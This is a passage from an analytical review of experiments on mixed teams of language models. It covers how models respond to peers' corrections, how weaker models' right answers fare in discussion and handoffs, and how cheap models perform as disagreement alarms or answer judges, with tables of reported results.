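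Each model first chose an answer alone and wrote a paragraph defending it. Then the models replied to one another, with an instruction at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Qian measured five things:

1. how much each model reported agreeing with the message it was answering
2. how much agreement an outside model found in the text of the reply
3. whether the model's answer changed after each turn
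4. how the probability of its chosen answer, and its support for its earlier reasoning, shifted
5. whether its last answer differed from its first

The instructions changed what the models wrote far more than which answers they chose. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. But they switched answers in only 4% to 5% of the sampled turns in two-model discussions, and their last answer matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

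Qian also privately told one model to oppose the other's conclusion. The other model then switched its answer only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% when the discussion ran naturally.

When a model reported strong agreement with an objection, it changed its answer in every case in groups of models from a single company, and in 55% of cases in groups of models from different companies. Each rate comes from 20 or fewer cases. In one case, the model switched after its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which its own reasoning had missed. Qian suggests that models rarely add points their partners missed when they all have the same prompt and similar knowledge, and that groups would gain more from members with different information or tools.

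The probability measurements suggest that the timing of a correction matters. Before Qwen3.8-27B stated an answer, it gave the option it later chose an average probability of 45.9%. Once its answer was in the discussion, the average rose to 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Later objections barely changed the probability, although they made Qwen less supportive of its earlier reasoning. Qian took these measurements with the models' reasoning switched off, so they may overstate how fixed the answers were. They are consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that a stronger model is easier to sway before it commits to an answer.

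The 92.2% to 96.6% range comes from survey questions about opinions, which have no right answers, so a model that kept its choice wasn't making a mistake. Neither model was stronger or weaker in the sense used here. Models also often agreed with each other's messages, which left them little reason to change. The range shows that models can have a lively exchange without changing their answers, but it doesn't measure how often recent models reject right corrections, such as when one model finds an error in another's sums.

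Some evidence suggests that the newest models are better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, found that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro did this better than five other models and gave up right answers in at most 25% of conversations. However, the pressure came from simulated users, not other models.

### Names, credentials and confidence

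Discussion software can show or hide who wrote each response. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested how author labels affect 12 open models. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer, and the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group or of another. The groups were model families, AI systems and humans, or two meaningless colour teams.

The models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials without labels, 16.7% when the peers belonged to their own group, and 7.6% when the peers belonged to another group. For model families alone, only the drop with peers from another group was statistically significant.

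One version of the experiment resembles a mixed panel in which several copies of a stronger model are wrong and a weaker model from another family is right. Seven peers from the model's own group gave a wrong answer, and an eighth, from the other group, gave the right one. With that peer present, models adopted their own group's wrong answer more often, in 21.4% of trials. A right answer from the model's own group made almost no difference (16.4%).

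Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. It halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7%, and the group labels then made little difference on average. The labels showed only which family a peer came from, not how accurate it was.

These results support hiding names when models answer without reasoning. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) compared discussions among copies of Llama-8B with and without cues about who was speaking. In its medical examples with the cues present, a copy reached the right conclusion but then deferred to a peer. These are selected examples, and all the speakers were equally able.

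Credentials have less consistent effects. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that an expert label influenced models more than group size did. But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no consistent relationship between a source's authority and how often eight models complied with a norm. A casual remark attributed to a few people produced about as much compliance as an order from an executive. More capable models didn't comply more or less often either. That experiment tested rules of behaviour, so it can't show whether authority helps a right answer.

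Sounding confident didn't reliably help the weaker side. Xu and colleagues also told some models to argue confidently and others to argue cautiously. When the weaker pair spoke first, either instruction reduced the share of disagreements that pair won by about 4 points. Accuracy was unchanged when the weaker models sounded confident and rose by 0.8 points when they sounded cautious.

None of these experiments told a stronger model how accurate its partner was on the task. Barkett's film-review experiment comes closest: the more capable GPT-4.1-nano moved towards its partner's rating about half as often when told it was the senior expert. Telling a stronger model both models' real track records might make it reject more wrong corrections, but could also make it dismiss right ones without checking them.

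## What happens to correct dissent in teams that mix strong and weak models?

Most experiments on mixed teams report only the team's final accuracy. A team can be more accurate than its members' vote without discussion and still do worse than its strongest member alone. Anyone who can run the team can also run that member alone, so the member's solo accuracy is the right baseline.

### Discussion among three unequal models

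Wynn and colleagues built teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest and Mistral the weakest on all three tests: CommonSenseQA, GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used 100 questions from each test and averaged five runs. The table shows the percentage of questions that the majority answered correctly, without discussion and after two rounds of it.

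| Team | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT, working alone | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
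| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Wynn and colleagues tried seven mixed teams on the three tests, and discussion lowered accuracy in 15 of the 21 comparisons. The teams with two GPT copies most resemble the case of a lone weaker dissenter. If the copies had often accepted a weaker member's right answers and seldom its wrong ones, their scores should have risen. The scores changed by −2.2 to +1.0 points, with standard errors mostly between 1 and 3 points, so any benefit was too small to detect.

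The clearest gains came when GPT was outnumbered. Discussion added 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K for the team of one GPT and two Llamas, and 5.6 and 3.4 points for the team of one GPT, one Llama and one Mistral. When only one member of these teams is right, it is most often GPT, so discussion was probably spreading the stronger model's answers. But the team of one GPT and two Mistrals lost accuracy on every test, and the scores don't show whether the Mistrals kept their own answers or GPT switched to theirs.

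Even the teams that gained rarely caught up with GPT alone. Mixed teams that included GPT produced 15 results after discussion, and only one beat the single GPT. That team, two GPTs and a Llama, scored 94.6 on GSM8K against the single GPT's 93.2, a difference within the margin of error.

A weaker partner hurt Llama more than it hurt the other models. Teams of two Llamas and one Mistral lost 7 to 8 points through discussion, about twice as much as teams of three Llamas, and finished with lower scores than a single Llama on every test.

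Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that, across all rounds and tests, members changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Members that had kept a right answer through the first round were more likely to drop it in the second. These counts pool strong and weak members, so they don't show how often a lone weaker member keeps a right answer when the others disagree.

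#### Paying for correct answers

Wynn and colleagues then tried offering the models a reward. Studies of political surveys had found that people show less partisan bias on factual questions when they are paid for right answers. The new prompt told each model that it would get a fixed payoff for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total payoff.

Prompting the models for correctness didn't make them drop right answers significantly less often, and in many cases they dropped more. The prompt doesn't help a model work out which answer is correct, so a model will still switch if a peer's wrong argument convinces it.

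#### Newer experiments

All three of these models date from 2023 or 2024, but more recent experiments with small models had similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-4B judged answers correctly 87.8% of the time on its own, but only 84.5% of the time on a panel with two weaker Qwen models. *The Cost of Consensus* tested teams of ten made up of five copies each of two small models. The mixed team did worse than the better of the two same-model teams in six of eight comparisons.

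*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also ran mixed teams, but it draws no conclusion about them because its software misread some numbers. In about a third of those teams, a model saw a figure that its teammate hadn't written.

There seems to be no published rerun of Wynn and colleagues' experiment with the strongest models of 2026.

### When the best member changes from question to question

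Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) used stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Each team had four different models, which answered alone, discussed the question for four rounds in random speaking order, and then voted. The study used 100 questions from each of five tests, including SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very hard questions from many fields.

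The "expert" on each question is the team member that did best on it, so it is sometimes one of the weaker models. The prompt named the expert in one version of the experiment but not in another. The last column of the table is oracle accuracy, which the paper calls "At Least One Correct". All figures are percentages.

| Test | Strongest member alone | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | At least one member right |
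|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 (GPT-5) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA | 78.0 (o4-mini) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 (Opus 4.5) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 (GPT-5) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 (GPT-4o-mini) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

When Pappu and colleagues told teams which member was the expert, the teams beat their strongest member on four of the five tests. They still fell 3.7% to 24.2% short of oracle accuracy, which no single member reaches. When the expert wasn't named, the shortfall was 6.3% to 41.1%. Pappu and colleagues cite the 6.3% to 41.1% range to conclude that teams underperform their best member even when they know who the expert is, but their table supports a weaker conclusion.

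A real system couldn't name the expert, because the experimenters had to know which answers were right to choose it. For SimpleQA, an automatic prompt optimiser even produced a prompt telling the team that the expert's first answer was known to be correct. In the more realistic version, where no expert was named, the team scored below its strongest member on every test. The gap was 2 points or less on four of the tests, which is well within chance on 100 questions, but 10.5 points on MATH-500.

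#### Was the expert strong or weak?

Pappu and colleagues don't split their results by whether the expert was the strongest member, but subtracting the strongest member's accuracy from the oracle accuracy in their table gives an estimate of the share of questions with a correct dissent. That share was about 5% on MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, 10% or 11% on GPQA and SimpleQA, and 18% or 19% on Humanity's Last Exam.

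The team's lead over its strongest member is an estimate of how many correct dissents the team adopted, minus the strongest member's right answers that it lost. When the team was told which member was the expert, this net gain was about three quarters of the correct dissents on SimpleQA, just under half on GPQA, two fifths on Humanity's Last Exam, a quarter on MATH-500 and none on MMLU-Pro. When it wasn't told, the net gain was zero or negative on all five benchmarks. The estimate is rough because discussion may also have produced some right answers that no member held at the start.

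Discussion helped the strongest member's answers much more. On its own, GPT-5 scored 29% on Humanity's Last Exam, while its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. A simple vote scored 14%, because the three weaker models could outvote GPT-5. Discussion doubled that to 28%, nearly matching GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini's answers spread in much the same way when it was outnumbered in Wynn and colleagues' teams.

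#### Compromise

Pappu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the models' habit of compromising. Their evidence comes from a different set of tasks, taken from research on human teams. In one, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The error is the total number of places by which the team's ranking differs from NASA's. One member received the reasoning of NASA's experts.

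The expert alone had an average error of about 15. Its team had an error of 25.1 when nobody knew who the expert was, and 25.4 when the prompt named the expert and told the others not to average. When all four members received the expert reasoning, the team's error was 16.2. Most of the added error therefore came from mixing an informed member with uninformed ones, not from discussion itself.

Another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, then labelled the turns in about 30 transcripts per task. Teams tended to fall further short of the expert when their uninformed members proposed middle positions more often (a correlation of 0.55 on the moon task), and less short when members deferred to the expert more often (−0.44). In one transcript, the expert declined to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. A teammate called the expert's reasoning valid but proposed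 eighth place as a compromise.

I don't think compromising explains the results on the question-and-answer tests. A team can average two rankings, but it can't average "B" with "D" on a multiple-choice question. The correlations also can't show that compromising caused the errors. The ranking teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and the expert differed from its teammates in what it had read, so we can learn little from the experiment about how a team treats a weaker member.

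The expert's influence also shrank as teams grew from two members to four and then eight. The correlation between team size and the team's shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59, depending on the task and on whether the team knew who the expert was.

Pulling every outlying opinion towards the middle weakens an expert's influence, but it may also weaken a saboteur's. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's error hardly changed. However, they ran only three trials of each arrangement, and a bad ranking may be easier to dilute than a bad answer. In one of Nilayam and colleagues' panels, a weaker model that kept defending wrong answers did make the stronger copies less accurate.

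### Mixing models or calling the best one

The argument for mixing models is that they know different things. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five published discussion methods with four models on nine tests. None of the methods beat a single model reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test. They then made one change, called Heter-MAD, which randomly picks GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B to write each reply in the discussion.

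Mixing the models improved every method Zhang and colleagues tried. The best result came from the procedure of Du and colleagues, where the mixed version averaged 76.7% across the nine tests, compared with 74.3% when the procedure used only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when it used only Llama. Zhang and colleagues report this as a 6.4% gain over the average of the two same-model versions.

A user who has both models would compare it with the better one, which makes the case much weaker. The averages below use each test's published scores.

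| Method | Average over nine tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, one step-by-step answer | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one step-by-step answer | 77.0 |
| Discussion, mixed models | 76.7 |
| Discussion with step-by-step prompts, GPT-4o-mini only | 78.2 |
| Discussion with step-by-step prompts, mixed models | 79.3 |

The mixed discussion did no better than asking GPT-4o-mini once. Mixing came out ahead only when the prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and then it beat a discussion among GPT copies by 1.1 points. All of that gain came from general-knowledge tests and grade-school maths. Mixing made the results slightly worse on harder maths and programming.

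Sampling GPT-4o-mini several times and taking the most common answer is a stronger baseline. On the seven tests where such a vote is possible, it scored 80.4%, compared with 82.1% for the mixed discussion with step-by-step prompts. This difference favors mixing, though it is small, and Llama was the weaker model on eight of the nine tests.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of the improvement to questions that only one of the two same-model teams had solved, including those only the weaker Llama team got right. But their design can't show whether a weaker member keeps its answer or gives it up, because the software draws each member's model again at every turn. A member that gave a right answer as Llama may be GPT-4o-mini in the next round.

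#### The members or the discussion?

A mixed team may gain from having varied members even if their discussion adds nothing. To separate these effects, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round discussion among three small models with a vote among nine independent answers from the same models in the same proportions. Both methods used nine answers, and the discussion did no better than the vote.

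In the same experiments, accuracy rose with the strength of the members, from 75.6% for teams of three weak models to 87.0% for three middling ones and 93.7% for three strong ones. Including more model families made no difference after accounting for members' strength. Mixed teams of weak and middling models beat their own best member by at least 10 points in 19 combinations of team and knowledge test, but the vote achieved that gain with less computation and slightly higher accuracy.

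This seems to contradict the result on Humanity's Last Exam, where discussion scored twice as high as a vote, probably in part because the exam team was less evenly matched. GPT-5 was about twice as accurate as each of its teammates there, so they outvoted it when every vote counted equally. Voting suits members of similar strength, because their right answers coincide more often than their wrong ones. A team with one outstanding member can avoid this problem by using that member alone.

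Using the strongest model alone also takes far less computation. In Pappu and colleagues' protocol, each of four models answers, restates its answer, speaks in four rounds and answers again, which comes to as many as 28 responses per question. When the models weren't told which of them was the expert, the result was no better than one response from the strongest model. The gain formula of Nilayam and colleagues also predicts that a stronger model gains nothing from a weaker peer.

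### Passing work along a chain

In many systems, one model drafts an answer and another checks it and writes the final version, without any discussion. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a single handoff of this kind. The sender was usually GPT-4o-mini. The receiver, one of five models, got the sender's message along with its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or the layout of a database. They compared the receiver's answer with the one it gave from the evidence alone, and called a question solvable if the receiver got it right from the evidence alone in at least two of three attempts.

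Across five tests, receivers who saw the message got 297 of 2,667 solvable questions wrong (11.1%). Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these changes and found that in 77 the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer.

The 11.1% understates the danger of a wrong message because it includes questions the sender got right. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, the sender got 92 questions wrong. The receiver, GPT-4o-mini, could solve 17 of those from the evidence, but it got only 6 of the 17 right after reading the sender's message. The sender was the same model, so neither was weaker.

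On BIRD, the other four receivers were all stronger than the sender, GPT-4o-mini, whose drafts were right 38.7% of the time. This is the reverse of correct dissent, because a weaker model's wrong answer reaches a stronger model that would have been right.

| Receiver | Right without the message | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 16 of 96 | 9 of 54 | −4.7 |
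| GLM-5 | 58.0% | 23 of 87 | 4 of 63 | −12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.0% | 24 of 75 | 6 of 75 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.7% | 18 of 70 | 12 of 80 | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.7% | 12 of 58 | 14 of 92 | +1.3 |

The four stronger receivers each dropped between a sixth and a third of their right answers. All four scored lower with the message than without it, although the declines for Qwen and DeepSeek could be due to chance. On MuSiQue questions, the sender was right 56% of the time. The three receivers that did better than that on their own lost 5 to 10 points from reading the draft, and the two that did worse gained 8 to 10. But on easier Wikipedia questions, three receivers slightly weaker than the sender still lost 6 to 8 points.

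#### A wrong message with the right answer inside it

Gong and colleagues also ran Kimi-K2.6 as the sender and GPT-4o-mini as the receiver on MuSiQue. Kimi is the stronger model when both have the evidence, but only 45.6% of its drafts were right. Of the 87 questions Kimi got wrong, GPT-4o-mini could solve 18 by itself, and its average score on those 18 fell by 22.8 points after it read Kimi's message. These 18 questions are the experiment's closest match to a weaker model being right while a stronger one is wrong.

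On the other 69, Kimi's wrong message raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 19.1 points. Kimi had often looked up the right facts and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. In 86% of the 22 cases where its message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. A system that discarded every message with a wrong final answer would also lose this help.

#### Why didn't the evidence protect the receiver?

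The sender's message hurt receivers in this experiment, although in decision theory extra information can't hurt someone who is free to ignore it. The receivers apparently couldn't ignore it, so Gong and colleagues tested several explanations. Calling the message an "unverified tool output" instead of a teammate's work, or removing the label, made no measurable difference. Receivers that answered before reading the message were overridden just as much. An instruction to put the evidence first didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning helped some models, hurt others and never removed the problem. In the reasoning that Gong and colleagues examined, receivers often cited the right evidence and then gave the sender's answer anyway.

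When the researchers rewrote a correct message to reach a wrong conclusion, accuracy fell in all 11 combinations of receiver and test that they tried, and when they corrected a wrong conclusion, accuracy rose in all 11.

Deleting every message doesn't solve the problem, because most drafts are right on some tests. With GPT-4o-mini as the receiver, it would have lowered the score by 7.7 points on MuSiQue and 21.8 on the Wikipedia questions. Deletion helps only if something can pick out the bad drafts, and the precision it needs depends on how many there are. On BIRD, where 61% of the drafts were wrong, about 66% of the flagged drafts would have to be wrong for deletion to break even. On the Wikipedia questions, where 13% were wrong, about 94% of the flagged drafts would have to be.

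Telling the receiver exactly where the sender's error was worked better than a general warning, and pointing it to the wrong place gave no improvement. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a correction should identify the faulty step.

### A strong lead with cheap workers

Companies increasingly deploy teams in which one capable model plans the work and delegates parts to cheaper models, and these teams sometimes run for hours. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a lead model splits a request into subtasks, assigns each to a worker based on ability and price, combines the results, and decides whether to start another round or stop.

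No published study appears to measure how often a weaker helper in a mixed team is right when the lead model is wrong, or what happens to its answer. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of one to five models twenty programming subtasks and compared how much faster larger teams finished. Every team used copies of a single model, so none had a weaker member. *SwarmBench* (2026) grades how well a lead model manages its helpers, and its criteria reward comparing the helpers' results instead of trusting one blindly. Such comparison would give a correct minority result a better chance, but the grade doesn't show how often the correct result wins.

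The handoff experiments are the closest substitute. They suggest that a strong lead reading a weaker worker's result may accept too much, since the stronger receivers on BIRD dropped their own right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Unlike those receivers, though, a lead usually hasn't worked on the subtask itself, so it often has no answer of its own to drop, and a worker's correct dissent would more likely be an objection to the lead's plan.

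## Can a cheap model serve as a check on an expensive one?

In a mixed team, a weaker model's right answer helps only if the team adopts it, but a cheap model can also help as a check when nobody adopts its answer. It can answer the same questions separately, so that disagreements show which answers to recheck, or it can judge the expensive model's answers, alone or on a panel with other cheap models.

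### Disagreement as an alarm

In the earlier invented set of 100 questions, the expensive model scores 80% and the cheap one 65%. Software compares their answers and asks for a re-check whenever they differ. Exactly one model is right on 31 questions, so all 31 are re-checked, and the expensive model is wrong on 8 of them. Both models are wrong on another 12 questions, and if their wrong answers match every time, none of those are re-checked.

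The alarm's *precision* is the share of alarms that point to a mistake by the expensive model, here 8 of 31. Its *recall* is the share of the expensive model's mistakes that set off an alarm, here 8 of 20. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. At that rate, the two models here would give different answers on about 5 of the 12 questions they both miss. Those alarms would be justified because the expensive model is wrong, even though the cheap model is wrong too.

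| What gets a re-check | Re-checks | Mistakes among them | Precision | Recall | Re-checks per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, if shared misses always match | 31 | 8 | 26% | 40% | 3.9 |
| Disagreements, if 5 shared misses differ | 36 | 13 | 36% | 65% | 2.8 |
| 31 questions at random | 31 | 6.2 | 20% | 31% | 5.0 |
| All questions | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 5.0 |

If the two models always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, flagging their disagreements is only slightly better than checking a random sample. It becomes much more useful when they give different wrong answers to the same question.

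The cheap model's answers also cost something. Suppose each costs a fraction *f* of a re-check. With 31 alarms and 8 mistakes found, the total cost per mistake is (31 + 100*f*)/8 re-checks, which is less than the 5 needed with random re-checking only if *f* is below 0.09. With 36 alarms and 13 mistakes found, *f* must be below 0.29. A model that costs a third as much as a re-check would therefore not be worth running as an alarm on these questions.

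The cheap model can help by flagging answers for re-checking, without persuading anyone and even if its own answers are discarded. Suppose a person or a test program re-checks the 36 flagged answers, corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils one in twenty of the right ones. That would gain 6.5 correct answers and lose 1.15.

Telling the expensive model about the disagreement is riskier. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) told models that an expert disagreed with their answer, and all five models that took the full benchmark became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. To break even, they needed to revise wrong answers roughly 5 to 9 times as readily as right ones. The open-weight models did so 4 to 6 times as readily, and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash only 1.1 to 2.9 times. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not one of the five, was selective enough to lose no accuracy.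 For the other models, a fresh attempt with no mention of the disagreement is probably safer.

### Alarms in working systems

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a method in which two models answer every problem and two more are called only if the first two disagree. On the MATH-500 problems, this matched the 95.6% accuracy of using all four models every time, with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of 4. On 30 harder competition problems, it matched the full panel's 70.0% with 3.2 calls. The extra models were needed on 3% of grade-school maths problems but on 60% to 70% of problems in the hardest tests, so the method saves least where mistakes are most common. All four models were strong, and the first stage cost less only because it used fewer of them.

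*GroundCascade* (2026) describes a system that finds the spot on a screen that an instruction refers to. A second model answers selected requests, and when the two answers differ, a third step called the "finalizer" decides. The paper reports that on one test, 390 requests got a second answer, 99 of them conflicted, and the finalizer's decisions on those 99 gained 18 right answers. Running the finalizer on the 291 requests where the answers agreed would have lost 24. On another test, 595 finalizer calls lost 5 right answers, so a good signal for when to re-check can't make up for a poor re-check.

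A cheap model sometimes exposes an error by accident. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the developers of a test system for code translation tried a second model to save money, and it disagreed with the main model on one piece of code. The disagreement led them to the first wrong translation they found that their checks had accepted.

#### What silence is worth

Liu derives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer, which no comparison of answers can catch. For two models of equal accuracy it reduces to

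silent error rate = *s*² × [(1 − *a*)² + *ρa*(1 − *a*)],

where *a* is the models' accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, and *s* is the chance that a model which errs picks the popular wrong answer. The bracket is the chance that both models are wrong. With *a* at 80% and *s* at 60%, two models with unrelated errors would share a wrong answer on about 1.4 questions in 100. At a correlation of 0.47, which Liu measured between models from different families, the figure is 4.1. Samples from a single model had a correlation of 0.68, which gives 5.4, and *s* would probably be higher for them as well.

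In Liu's tests of four models, unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, where the whole panel gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions. The GPQA figure needs some caution because the panel's overall score there was 36.9%, less than half of what o4-mini scored alone in Pappu and colleagues' tests.

The second model therefore has to be a different one. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) paired an expensive model with a compressed copy of itself, whose internal numbers were rounded more coarsely. Disagreement between the two versions predicted mistakes about as well as the original model's own uncertainty, which is available without running a second model. Asking the same version again with the answer options in a different order worked better.

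*Wrong Together* (2026) tested which signals predict a faulty estimate when six models simulate users' responses. It scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that a random faulty case gets a higher alarm score than a random sound one (0.5 is guesswork). For five of the six models, disagreement with the other models scored 0.75 to 0.80, while the spread of the model's own repeated samples scored 0.51 to 0.58. However, 58% of the variation in the models' errors was common to all six.

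A second model can even raise the alarm without answering. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure how surprising each word or word fragment is:

surprise = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's fragments).

The surprise is 2 if the reader gives every fragment a probability of 50%, and 20 if it gives every fragment 5%. On the MMLU test, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. But the reader was the more accurate model in all the pairs whose results the paper highlights. Encouragingly, Gorbett and Jana found no link on MMLU between the size of the accuracy gap between the two models and how well the score worked, but they don't show that a clearly weaker reader would do as well.

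### Finding an answer and checking one

A cheap model used as an alarm can only compare its answer with the expensive model's, so it is unreliable on problems it can't solve. It might do better as a judge, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying. Similarly, a weaker model can check a completed Sudoku grid, or a program if it can run the tests.

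A language model can also learn to check answers without learning to produce them. One kind of judge scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that such a judge can separate right answers from wrong ones even when training raises the probability of the right answers by no more than a constant factor. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing the right answer, tripling that chance could be enough for it to recognise the answer, though it would still almost never write it. In the paper's experiment, a small model, Pythia-1B, learned to check whether a route visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, but did not learn to find such routes.

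Checking is easy in these cases because the answer contains everything the checker needs. A claim that no such route exists can't be checked this way. Neither can a bare option letter on a science exam, because a judge without the answer key has to work out the answer itself.

#### How well weaker models check

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models check solutions without an answer key. It used 15 models, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, on maths, knowledge and reasoning problems from 12 tests. Each model solved problems and judged every model's solutions right or wrong, writing out its reasoning before each verdict.

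Their results cast doubt on using a cheap model as a check. The stronger the model that wrote a solution, the less often checkers caught its mistakes. Checkers were also more likely to reject correct solutions when the problem was hard. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, most consistently on problems of medium difficulty. On easy problems, being better at solving made little difference to checking.

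Qwen2.5-7B was as useful a checker as GPT-4o on solutions by strong models and on very easy or very hard problems, but only because neither helped much there. Having the cheap model answer and the expensive one check looked better. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions of both Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the gap between the two Gemma models shrank by 75.7%.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Three models checked their own solutions to very hard maths problems step by step, and human annotators marked the same steps. Each model consistently judged a higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, and the paper concludes that a checker may not need to be as strong as the solver. However, a checker that approved every step would match the solver's score, because it would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right. The result therefore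 shows only that the models did better than approving everything. It also doesn't test a weaker checker, because each model checked its own work.

### Cheap judges with an answer key

A judge's task is much easier if it is given the right answer. *SLMJury* tested 16 small models this way. Each received a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts in each setting. The best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, agreed with the scoring program 89.55% of the time.

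The leading judges scored 92% to 97% on maths and 76% to 80% on a common-sense test. Some of their apparent mistakes may be due to faulty labels. On the easier of two science tests, where a judge only has to compare an option letter with the key, the three leading judges all scored between 87.8% and 88.1%. Scores that close together suggest faulty labels as much as faulty judging. Accepting wrong solutions accounted for 60% to 65% of these three judges' mistakes, and this is the more harmful kind of mistake for a check.

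Letting a judge reason for longer sometimes made it less accurate. Qwen2.5-3B was 96.0% accurate at judging solutions to a harder version of the grade-school maths test when it could write only ten tokens (a few words), but 85.5% accurate when it could reason at length. According to *SLMJury*, the model tended to follow the solution's plausible steps to the wrong conclusion, even when it had the reference answer.

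In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges the harder task of passing or failing written olympiad proofs, with a reference proof for comparison. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human graders on 200 proofs.

| Judge | Agreement with human graders | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
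| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | nothing |

Two of the cheap judges were statistically no worse than the expensive ones. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%, but the conclusion held with the averages. The expensive judges were still better at ranking proofs by quality. Grayzel cites a concurrent study by Naik and colleagues (2026), in which cheap judges without a model proof trailed the best models by about 10%. The cheap judges apparently needed the model proof to match the expensive ones.

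In real use there is often no answer key, and producing one costs money. A compromise is to use the cheap judge's score to decide when to pay for a reliable check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), GPT-4o-mini attempted maths problems and small Sudokus, and DeepSeek-Chat scored each solution or move from 0 to 1. When the score was inconclusive, the system could use the reliable check, which compared the answer with the known solution. The more the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, the more often such a system has to pay for the reliable check.

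### Panels of cheap judges

Combining cheap judges by simple vote gained almost nothing in *SLMJury*. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone. The paper attributes the small gain to the judges' shared mistakes. Grayzel's three cheap judges scored 85.5% by majority vote, lower than the best of them scored alone.

Grayzel then required all three judges to pass a proof, so any one of them could block it. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, 85.5% of those that passed were good, compared with 74.4% under majority voting, but the panel passed only 77.7% of the good proofs, down from 91.2%. Overall agreement with the human graders was about the same. The unanimous rule suits cases where approving a bad proof would do serious harm.

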